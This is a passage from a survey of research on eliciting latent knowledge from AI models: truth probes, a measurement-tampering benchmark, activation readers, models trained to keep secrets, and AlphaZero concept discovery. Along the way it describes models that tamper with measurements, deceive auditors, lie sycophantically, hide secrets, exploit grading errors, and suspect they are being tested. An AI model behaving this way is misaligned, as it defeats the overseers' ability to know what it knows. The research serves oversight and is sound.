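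They also tried a simple form of anomaly detection that treated the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions as normal. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without using any examples of Bob's errors.

These results are good evidence that a simple probe can ignore the answer a model is about to give, but weaker evidence that it tracks the truth. Fine-tuning taught every model to associate the correct answers with Alice, who is never wrong, so a probe that only predicted Alice's answers would also get a perfect score. A human simulator does the same wherever people judge correctly.

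### The vault as a computer program

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, came closest to building the SmartVault. In their main dataset, each case is a short Python program that creates a vault containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then run code that may change the vault. At the end, three measurements check the vault: the greatest shine among its contents, the greatest hardness, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one case, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the vault so that it always reports the right shine and description. The robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

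A model, which corresponds to ARC's predictor, first learns to predict the measurements, including tampered ones. The researchers also have 5,000 trusted programs, built from simple actions that never make all the measurements look good when the diamond is gone. Another 20,000 programs are untrusted. They include more complicated actions, and in a tenth of them all the measurements look good although the diamond is gone. The task is to distinguish these cases from those in which the diamond is still there, without true labels for the untrusted programs.

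Several methods train a probe on the model's activations. One trains the probe to recognize programs whose measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests that somebody tried to tamper and only partly succeeded. It then applies the probe to programs whose measurements all look good. Another removes the direction in the activations that represents "all measurements look good" and trains a probe on what remains, using only the trusted programs.

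The paper tries these methods on three other datasets as well.

| What people want to know | How the measurements mislead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | Code replaces the diamond or alters the checks | Four methods clearly beat simple baselines |
| Did an AI in a story reach its profit target? | The AI plans to deceive the auditor | The probe for disagreement does best but is far from perfect |
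| Did a text meet a condition that triggers certain edits? | Other conditions trigger similar edits | The probe for disagreement beats the baselines but falls well short of a probe trained on true labels |
| Is a program correct? | A wrong program passes all the tests shown | No method gets much beyond the baselines |

The paper contradicts itself on how good the vault result is. Its main text says no method comes close to a probe trained on the true labels, but its summary of the datasets says four methods do. In the stories, some probes trained only on trusted cases did worse than chance, ranking the faked profits above the real ones. So a rule that works on every trusted case can rank other cases backwards.

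Looking for disagreement among measurements also works only if some attempts at tampering fail. In the vault data, 15% of the untrusted programs falsified some measurements but not others. A careful planner that acted only when it could falsify all of them would leave no such examples. Roger and colleagues call the vault their least realistic dataset and warn that methods may succeed on it by exploiting patterns that wouldn't occur elsewhere.

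### Other subjects and harder questions

Later work reached seemingly conflicting results on whether models have one general direction for truth or a separate one for each kind of question. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes generalize reasonably well with little supervision and called them a promising approach to ELK. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task often fail on another, and concluded that models don't have a universal signal for truth.

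Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and specialized truth directions. They trained probes on Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but these probes did barely better than chance at detecting sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

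To create the sycophantic cases, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again as a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, though the claimed expertise might sometimes have actually changed the model's belief. This failure is especially important for ELK because it occurs when a model says what a person wants to hear.

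A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on every kind. So a general direction exists, but people found it only with labels for the difficult cases. The model also doesn't seem to use this direction to answer. Pushing the activations along it made the model slightly less confident in correct answers, while pushing them along specialized directions made it more confident. What the general direction represents may therefore not count as latent knowledge by the criteria of Christiano and colleagues.

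The ordinary training that turns a model into an assistant may make truth probes generalize less well. In Llama models, probes for the other kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy before this training, but only about 0.6 after it.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied the difficulty of the statements they tested. The simplest were statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Harder ones required counting how many cities in a list are in a given country, or doing up to three arithmetic operations. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, probes for the simplest statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on. Probes for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists became accurate only in much later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts, and fail when the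 model has to compute and store intermediate results.

They also found a probe with the wrong label. Between the fourth and tenth layers, it was nearly perfect on simple statements but got negated statements almost exactly backwards, rating "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. At this depth, the probe had probably learned something closer to whether a city and a country go together. By the middle layers, it handled both kinds of statement. Someone who tested only statements without "not" would have had no reason to suspect the earlier probe.

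The poor results on harder questions don't prove that the models store their answers in a complicated form. Poulis and colleagues label each statement by whether it's true, but their models, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters, may sometimes fail to work out the answer. In those cases, there is no latent knowledge to elicit.

### Two recent proposals

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, claims to combine interpretability and ELK in one method. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It looks for features that are more active when the prompt contains the correct answer than when it contains a wrong one. It keeps those that make the model more likely to give the correct answer, strengthens them, and then reads the model's answer. The preprint reports an average accuracy of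 84.7%, compared with 78.5% for CCS and 75.6% for a linear probe.

According to the preprint's formulas, however, the method needs the correct answer to every question before it starts. It then pushes the model toward that answer and counts a success when the model gives it. Given a wrong answer, the same steps would look for features that push the model toward that one instead. A linear probe isn't given the answers to the test questions, so the comparison is unfair.

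The preprint's numbers are also inconsistent. Its detailed results average 83.4% for MechELK, 74.0% for CCS and 68.4% for the linear probe. It reports a 34% reduction in false positives, but the rates it gives fall from 28.4% to 12.7%, a 55% reduction. CCS beats the labelled probe in every comparison, the reverse of what Mallen and colleagues found. The preprint also wrongly credits them with inventing CCS. Its results are therefore not evidence that anyone can extract from a model an answer they don't already have.

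*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) addresses ELK without reading the model's internals. People often can't give a model perfect feedback, but they may be able to describe the flaws in their feedback. So the method pairs each training example with a description of its evaluator. When people later use the model, they describe an ideal evaluator, hoping the model will use its knowledge of good answers.

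In one experiment, a language model learned from politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When asked for unbiased writing, it was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the method offset only part of the damage from the slanted data.

In another experiment, a model checked one-digit sums and earned rewards for agreeing with the user even when the user was wrong. The labels showed how easily the evaluator was swayed. When told that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, a level it had never seen in training, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without the labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six worked well and three failed.

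If the method works on harder problems, it could help people get answers that their feedback alone wouldn't reward. But it can't show what the model's activations represent. A model that imagines an ideal evaluator may answer as a very careful person would, which is how ARC's more thorough human simulator answers.

### Facts that people already know

In the experiments with probes, the researchers already knew the right answers. Mallen and colleagues say they couldn't practically test questions that defeat human experts, because they would have no way to measure success. Their "hard" questions involved things like larger numbers and less populous cities. Researchers also know the answer when they plant a secret in a model, as Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) did in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, because they choose the secret themselves.

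These results are probably better than a microscope user would get. People constantly write about capital cities, sums and whether a movie is any good, so representing these things compactly helps a model predict their writing. In the miasma example, nobody has ever written about viruses. A model trained on that writing might represent viruses just as compactly, but none of these experiments test that.

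The experiments count against the idea that severe ontology mismatch is everywhere. For many familiar facts, the translation from a language model's activations to human terms is about as simple as possible. A breaker who wants to describe a realistic predictor, not just a possible one, would have to explain why the diamond's presence should be so much harder to translate.

One possible reason is that the predictor has to compute the diamond's location from a long, unfamiliar plan rather than retrieve a stored fact, such as that Paris is in France. This makes the task more like counting and arithmetic, on which truth directions were less reliable. Much of what scientists hope to learn from a model may also have to be computed.

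The advantage of having correct labels seems more likely to carry over to stronger models. In the experiments on movie reviews, sycophancy and the Python vault, probes did much better when people had correct labels for the difficult cases. Stronger models will probably represent the beliefs of more people, and represent them better, so there will be more wrong features that a search without such labels could pick out.

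## Can a true reading be told from an invented one?

A linear probe leaves little room for invention because its output is just a weighted sum of activations. Since 2024, researchers have also been building activation readers, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations or answer questions about them in words. Because a reader is a language model, it can give a plausible answer to almost any question people ask without using the activations.

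This gives researchers a way to test ARC's worry that a rich enough interpretation can invent the structure it is meant to find. Suppose a reader receives the activations of the vault's predictor and answers that the diamond is on its pedestal. The answer may come from what the predictor has inferred. But the reader might instead have recovered the footage from the activations and judged it as a person would, or ignored the activations and relied on its own knowledge that diamonds in vaults usually stay there. In either of the last two cases, the reader has the human simulator's fault, even though nobody trained it to imitate a person.

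To find out where an answer comes from, researchers need a fact that the target model has learned but that the reader can't get from the input text or its own knowledge, so they usually plant one in the target model.

### A secret word

In a May 2025 experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google, to play a version of the party game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about a secret word but never says the word or confirms a correct guess. The word never appears in the copy's training data or prompts, so the copy has to infer it from the example hints.

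The researchers tried two ways of reading the word from the activations. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, as if the model had to choose its next word at that point. The lens gave "smile" a high probability in the later middle layers while the copy whose word was "smile" wrote its hints. For the second method, they looked for the most active features of a sparse autoencoder. For comparison, they tried several methods that need only the model's text.

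| Method | Copies whose word came up in at least one of ten attempts | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the word directly | 0% | 0% |
| Make the model complete "My secret word is", before any play | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three turns of play | 70% | 57.5% |
| Let another language model guess from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per attempt | 35% | 12% |
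| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | 55% | 35% |

Reading the activations worked much better than asking directly, but the model that guessed from the hints found the most words, so the hints gave the secret away. Cywiński and colleagues give little weight to this result because guessing probably wouldn't work on a model hiding something more complicated, such as an objective.

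Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, then tested three kinds of secret. The first was again a secret word. The second was the user's gender, which the model used in its advice but denied knowing. The third was an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into random-looking characters. The model followed the instruction but wouldn't reveal it. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret using one method at a time.

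One control was to take the same readings from the original model, before it was taught the secret. These readings didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it, except with the coded instruction, because the original model could already decode some Base64. So for the other secrets, the auditor's improvement must have come from something the secret-keeping model had learned.

But methods that used only text still did best. One made the model complete a sentence such as "My secret is:", and another had it write the user's next line instead of its own. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time on the user's gender and the coded instruction. Reading the activations helped less when the auditor asked for the secret outright. This is probably because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, and its activations may then not contain it. In that test, almost every method failed on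 the secret word.

The readings looked much better in an earlier draft. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the models for the secret word and the user's gender without any unrelated conversations, which biased the activations toward the secret. In the later version, unrelated examples outnumber the secret-related ones by ten to one. The models in the May experiment were trained only on the game, so the results for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder are probably too high as well.

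### Training a reader on activations

LatentQA, a method from 2024, trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Researchers give one model a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and record its activations during a conversation. They ask a second model, usually a copy of the first, a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The question comes with placeholder words, and the researchers insert the recorded activations at those positions. They train the second model to give the correct answer, which they know because they gave the first model its instruction.

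Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider range of tasks. They added yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the reader predicts the words just before or after the recorded passage, for about a million examples in total. They insert an activation $v$ by adding it to the reader's own state $h$ at the placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

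$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

None of the training activations came from a model with a planted secret. The readers still found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. For the coded instruction, the scores were 59% and 52%. The readers also matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three kinds of secret.

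An accuracy of 21% is good for this test, but about four in five answers were still wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the readers often guess and are not trained to express doubt. Someone who asks about the vault would get a fluent answer whether the reading was true or invented.

The training examples also don't rule out a human simulator. To answer the question about the pirate, a reader could recover the conversation from the activations and then judge its tone the way anyone who read the conversation would. Its answers would get full marks in training, but people would learn nothing from them about the target model that they couldn't learn from the text.

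### What the reader already knew

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers do this. It used questions from earlier evaluations of readers, such as which currency a certain country uses. A reader trained with LatentQA got the target's activations, while an ordinary copy of the same model got only the input text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, both were right 64% of the time. With Ministral 8B, the reader was right 61% of the time and the ordinary copy 68%.

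Then they trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary model answer the questions from the reconstruction. When the reconstructing model could use the activations at every word, this method did about as well as the reader on most of the questions. The reader could therefore have reached its score by recovering the text, although this doesn't prove that it did.

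For a stricter test, they taught a target model the favorite foods, sports and so on of people who don't exist. In the first version, the facts fitted the names, so that someone with an Italian name might come from Italy. The reader gave the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, the reader's score fell to 3%. Its answers from the activations of the model trained on shuffled facts matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was mostly answering from its own associations with the names. When the names and facts were both made up, the reader scored zero on every question.

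In the reverse test, they taught the invented facts to the reader but not to the target. A faithful reader should have had nothing to report. This one gave the invented answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but only the reader had learned what those answers were.

In the vault example, a reader like this could report a theft that the predictor never inferred, because the reader knew more about thieves. It could also miss a theft that the predictor inferred by a method unknown to the reader. The second error is worse for microscope AI, because people want to use it to learn what no other model or person knows.

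Karvonen and colleagues' readers did somewhat better on a version of the test with shuffled facts. Three open models averaged about 14%, compared with about 5% without training, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The readers had never seen these facts and couldn't guess them from the names, so at least some of the correct answers must have come from the activations. The scores may be low partly because the activations didn't represent the facts robustly. The target models gave the right fact more than 80% of the time when asked an open-ended question, but did little better than chance on a yes-or-no version of the same question.

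So a reader can use activations to obtain information that nobody gave it. But it produces invented readings in the same way and with the same confidence as true ones, and its readings are most likely to be right when it could have produced them without the activations.

### Rebuilding the activation from words

People could avoid the need for labelled answers by checking whether a description contains enough information to recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models at Anthropic to do this. One model writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and the other turns the description back into an activation $\hat{h}(z)$. Training rewards the first model with

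$$r = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

so a description scores well if it lets the second model get close to the original. To make the descriptions readable, they first trained the pair on summaries of the text that had produced each activation. The finished pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation among activations.

The descriptions contained false claims at a substantial rate. This rate stayed about the same throughout training, though one would expect it to fall, since a false claim shouldn't help anyone recover the activation. One description of a text about Korean historical records, for example, named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Such a claim may still be useful to the second model, because it points to roughly the right subject. Reconstruction was worse after removing false claims related to the text than after removing unrelated ones.

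Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four description writers that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the text failed to support or contradicted between 76% and 93% of the descriptions' claims. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave several other names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. The measure is somewhat harsh, since it could also count a true claim about what the model expects to come next as unsupported. The descriptions were still informative, because a judge who saw only them could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

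When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found no such increase in their Claude models, but neither group found that better reconstruction led to fewer unsupported claims.

Lek and colleagues also found that the reward can miss useful information. When all activations have length one, the smallest average error that the second model can achieve for a description is

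$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of these directions, but the average of left and right is zero, so the error is 2 with or without the description. Their alternative gives the second model a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from "right" or "up", then "horizontal" settles the matter. In their experiments, this kept most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims. But it still doesn't reward a claim for being true.

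Interventions provide better evidence that some descriptions are accurate. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that would end in "rabbit", the description of its activation from before the second line began mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The rhyme changed about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common new endings. The edit may simply have promoted the word "mouse", so they also tested a prompt that rewarded even numbers although the user wanted an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, even though the edit contained no numbers.

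Their result that looks most like eliciting latent knowledge is harder to interpret. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in its grading system, partly by giving it documents about a fictional Oxford study of those errors. The descriptions sometimes named the study, although the description writer's training data didn't include the documents. However, the description writer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so the name may have come from its own memory. Some evidence against this is that the grading errors came up in descriptions from the middle of the network, where earlier work had located the concept, but not in those from a later layer. The source of the name might not matter to an auditor, because anything in the copy's memory must have come from the model under investigation, but it matters to someone who wants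 to know what that model is using at a particular moment.

### Several explanations of the same network

Tracing a computation by hand avoids relying on a reader that can make things up, but it may still not yield a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that many explanations of the small networks it studied passed strict causal tests equally well. This matters less if all the explanations give the same answer to the question that matters. If every explanation of the vault's predictor that passes the tests implies that the diamond is gone, the owner doesn't need to know which one is correct. But the explanations may agree on every tested case and disagree about tampering that nobody can see.

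One way to test whether a method is inventing the structure it finds is to apply it to a network with random weights. That network has learned nothing, so if the method finds the same algorithm there as in a trained network, it can't be detecting something the trained network learned. The complicated maps of Sutter and colleagues fail this test because they also match random networks to the algorithm.

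Sparse autoencoders need the same control. They will split any activations into features, even those of a random network, and people can often think of a label for a feature. The labels are evidence of learning only if they fit a trained network's features clearly better than a random network's. A label for a random network's feature can still be accurate, because the network's activations depend on the input and a feature could respond to the word "diamond". The control separates what a network has learned from what was already in its input. The comparison with the original model in the experiments on secrets is stricter, because the original model has learned language and lacks only the secret.

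### What a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), introduces a way to read words from activations without a second language model. The researchers measure how a small change to an activation in layer $\ell$ affects the model's final layer, at the same word and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand texts to get a matrix $J_\ell$, and then apply the model's own output step, $W_U$:

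$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

The Jacobian lens ranks the words that an activation tends to make the model output, now or later. It doesn't use a reader, so it can't add facts from a reader's memory.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out $3^2 - 2$. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. The researchers could also change what the model reported. When they asked it to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer". After they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model named rugby.

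The parts of the activations that the lens picks out account for at most 10% of the variance, but they have most of the influence on what the model reports. For various concepts, the researchers split the model's representation into a part that the lens could express and a remainder with about 93% of the variance. Swapping the first part for that of another concept brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The remainder's effect on the answers disappeared when they also stopped it from affecting the first part in later layers.

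This shows that a model can use information without being ready to report it. It doesn't show that a model can't express 90% of its knowledge, because variance doesn't measure knowledge. In another experiment, the model correctly continued a story in the past tense, although the word "past" never appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same story.

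This is fairly encouraging for narrow elicitation, since asking a question was enough to bring a familiar property into the part the model can report. But it also means that the predictor could be using the fact that somebody has tampered with the camera even when the lens doesn't show it.

Microscope AI has a harder problem. The lens has one direction for each entry in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or a piece of one. The paper describes extensions to phrases, but a concept nobody has named could still appear only through words for related things. In the miasma example, the lens might show "sick", "guests" and "spread" without showing what connects them. The concept of the virus might also be in the remainder, where the model uses it automatically and no method based on what the model is ready to say would find it.

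### Checking a single answer

An owner who asks about one vault needs to know whether that answer is a guess. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five measures of confidence on the secret-word task. Asking a reader to state its own confidence gave no useful signal with any of the four readers they tested. The best method was to list the possible answers beforehand and have the reader score each one. When people couldn't list them, it helped to ask twenty times and see how often the answers agreed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly trust a claim more when it appears in the descriptions of several neighboring words. These methods catch unstable guesses, but they would miss a reader that consistently answers as a person would, because its answers would always agree.

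Another option is to have the reader write out the text its answer relies on, so that people can inspect it. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first reconstruct the source text from the activation, then have a separate model, which they don't train for the task, answer from that text. Li and colleagues suspected that other readers also answer from a reconstruction of the source text, but without showing it. Because this method works the same way, it seems best suited to recovering what the model read.

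A concept may be present in an activation even if a reader doesn't mention it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence from a reader's ability to put it into words, and describes readers with blind spots for particular concepts.

| Control | What it can expose | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Give another model only the input text | Answers that the text already gives away | Text that people can't interpret well enough to make the comparison |
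| Teach a fact to the target and not the reader, or the reverse | Answers from the reader's own knowledge | Facts that nobody planted |
| Use the same method on the original model or a random network | Structure that the method finds everywhere | Wrong labels on things the network did learn |
| Edit the description and rerun the model | Descriptions that have no effect on the model | Two meanings that affect the output in the same way |
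| Repeat the question or compare neighboring words | Unstable guesses | Errors that the reader makes every time |

None of these controls covers a claim about something that people can neither observe nor plant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem when descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They couldn't check this directly, so they changed the circumstances in ways that should make such a suspicion stronger or weaker. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and more often when the researchers pushed the activations toward the idea of a test. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic never made the mentions more common and usually made them rarer. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something real, although the frequency of the mentions doesn't measure how strong the suspicion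 is.

The same approach would work for the vault if people could make an undetectable theft more or less likely without changing anything a person would believe. They could do this for a type of tampering they had invented themselves, but they wouldn't know what to change for a type that only the predictor can model.

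## What has been learned from models that exceed human experts

Researchers can test a method for reading a model's knowledge by planting a secret in the model, because they already know the answer. Microscope AI, however, is supposed to supply knowledge that nobody has, so testing it requires extracting something new from a model and checking whether it's right. Few studies have tried this, and the most thorough one is about chess.

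AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player without seeing a human game. Its neural network takes in a position, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to search possible continuations. AlphaZero is an agent trained to win, whereas Olah had in mind a model trained only to predict. Studying it can therefore show whether people can learn from a strong model's internals, but not whether a pure predictor would contain as much knowledge.

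In earlier work, McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to find many human chess concepts in the network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. (They had released a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023.)

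### From a search tree to a direction

Schut's Oxford thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), describes how she and her colleagues selected positions to study. They generated 1,308 games from varied openings and compared two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other and both better than the best human players. They kept 3,974 positions in which the two versions ranked different moves as best and the choice mattered according to the stronger version's evaluation.

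In each position, the search produces a line of play that it rates highest, along with several worse lines. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activations at step $t$ of the best line and $z_t^-$ its activations at the same step of a worse one. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

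Here $T$ is the length of the line, and $\lVert v \rVert_1$ adds up the sizes of the vector's components, so minimizing it keeps most of them at zero. The result is a direction along which the best line scores at least as high as the worse one at every step. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. (Taken literally, a vector of zeros would satisfy the formula, so the actual procedure presumably also requires a margin.)

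The method needs no human labels because it uses AlphaZero's own ranking of the lines instead. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a forum post on the study, connects it to Burns's argument that such methods should keep working on superhuman systems and so offer an average-case approach to ELK.

A direction found in this way means very little by itself. One of the layers they used has 16,384 numbers. If the lines are ten moves deep and worse lines branch off at five points, a position supplies about 50 inequalities, and adjusting 16,384 numbers can nearly always satisfy that many. This is ARC's worry about rich interpretations. Schut and colleagues expected that many of their directions would apply only to the position they came from, or would represent something people already knew.

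The researchers first tested the method on known concepts. On new positions, the inequalities held about 99% of the time for directions representing particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes from a standard test set, and 76% for quantities that the chess engine Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. When they pushed the network's activations along the direction for a strategic theme, AlphaZero could solve more puzzles on that theme. This is good evidence that the method can find directions AlphaZero uses, but it covers only themes that people had already named. The evidence for the new concepts comes from two filters.

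### Filtering for useful and new concepts

One filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's games for other positions that satisfied the same inequalities, and called these positions prototypes. They used as a student an early version of AlphaZero whose moves matched the finished version's on fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes. They trained the student to copy the finished version's moves on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

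This filter removed 97.6% of the directions. In the reported examples, the student learned as much about the concept from 50 passes through a small set of prototypes as it would have from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. Students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than students taught with random positions did, so the prototypes may have helped partly because they were better chess lessons in general.

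The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. For each set, they computed the main directions in which the activations vary. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's main directions reconstructed the concept's direction better than the human ones did, however many main directions they used. This removed a further 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original directions passed both filters.

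"Novel" here means more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. Some players may already know an idea that counts as novel. The comparison also favors AlphaZero's games, because the concepts came from them.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions according to the paper, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, which differed between players. They first solved four puzzles per concept unaided. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the line it had calculated. Finally, they solved four new puzzles per concept. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together.

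| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because if the changes are whole numbers of puzzles, follow this pattern and add up to 11, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, not seven. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but the result is much less secure than the published figure suggests. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and a proof of concept.

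One of the concepts shows what the players were learning. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn move next to the black king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and then keeps developing, which would lose without the provoked pawn move. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four moves for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

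AlphaZero's moves also served as the correct answers, so the grandmasters' scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. Agreement matters because AlphaZero plays better than people, which anyone can check by counting wins. The scores may miss some learning. Schut reports that in the final stage players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one.

The larger problem is that the study had no control. Schut acknowledges that the players had no puzzles on a concept they hadn't been taught. They might have improved by learning to look for the kind of move an engine would play. She doubts that this explains much, since top players already work with engines all the time, and adds that such learning would be useful anyway. But it would be a different result from learning the particular concepts.

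It's also unclear how much the network's internals helped the grandmasters learn. The grandmasters saw only moves and lines of play, not directions or activations. Anyone who runs AlphaZero can get moves and lines from it, and players had been learning from its published games for years. Schut and colleagues used the internals to choose and group the puzzles. In Olah's terms, the players may have been using an oracle with a good teacher rather than a microscope. To find out whether using the internals helped, the researchers would need to teach other players with equally hard puzzles chosen without looking inside the network. They made a similar comparison for the student network but not for people.

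Nobody measured how much of AlphaZero's skill the players acquired. The study didn't test whether they won more games afterwards, and their agreement with AlphaZero on a few dozen puzzles can't be converted into a share of its strength.

### Knowing a concept without knowing what it is

Schut's thesis presents the chess study as one application of a general program for learning from models. Researchers decide what an explanation must do for its user, locate the knowledge in the model, verify that it influences the model's behavior, and translate it into terms people can understand. The chess study largely skips the last step by teaching from examples. This avoids the problem of false interpretations, because researchers don't have to say what a direction represents.

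Nobody can say exactly what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and defensive goals, but they admit that it isn't clear what the concept's examples have in common for AlphaZero. To find out more, they built a graph linking the new concepts to concepts that people had labelled. The concept had strong links to "space" and "recapture", but the graph contains 29% of all possible links, so a link alone is weak evidence of what a concept means.

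Another part of the thesis used artificial images in which red things were often triangles. The direction for "red" became mixed with the one for "triangle", much as the "smile" vector also made faces look more feminine. In a standard test, color then appeared to play a larger role in how a network recognized striped triangles. A new chess concept could be a similar mixture, and people would have no independent idea of it for comparison.

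Translation may also become harder in the parts of a model that matter most. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien, which fits Olah's guess about very capable models. But accuracy may also fall because layers close to the output have dropped information that the network no longer needs to choose a move.

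### A signal in blood samples

Biologists can test a claim drawn from a model without relying on that model. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt by the interpretability company Goodfire to do this with Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente.

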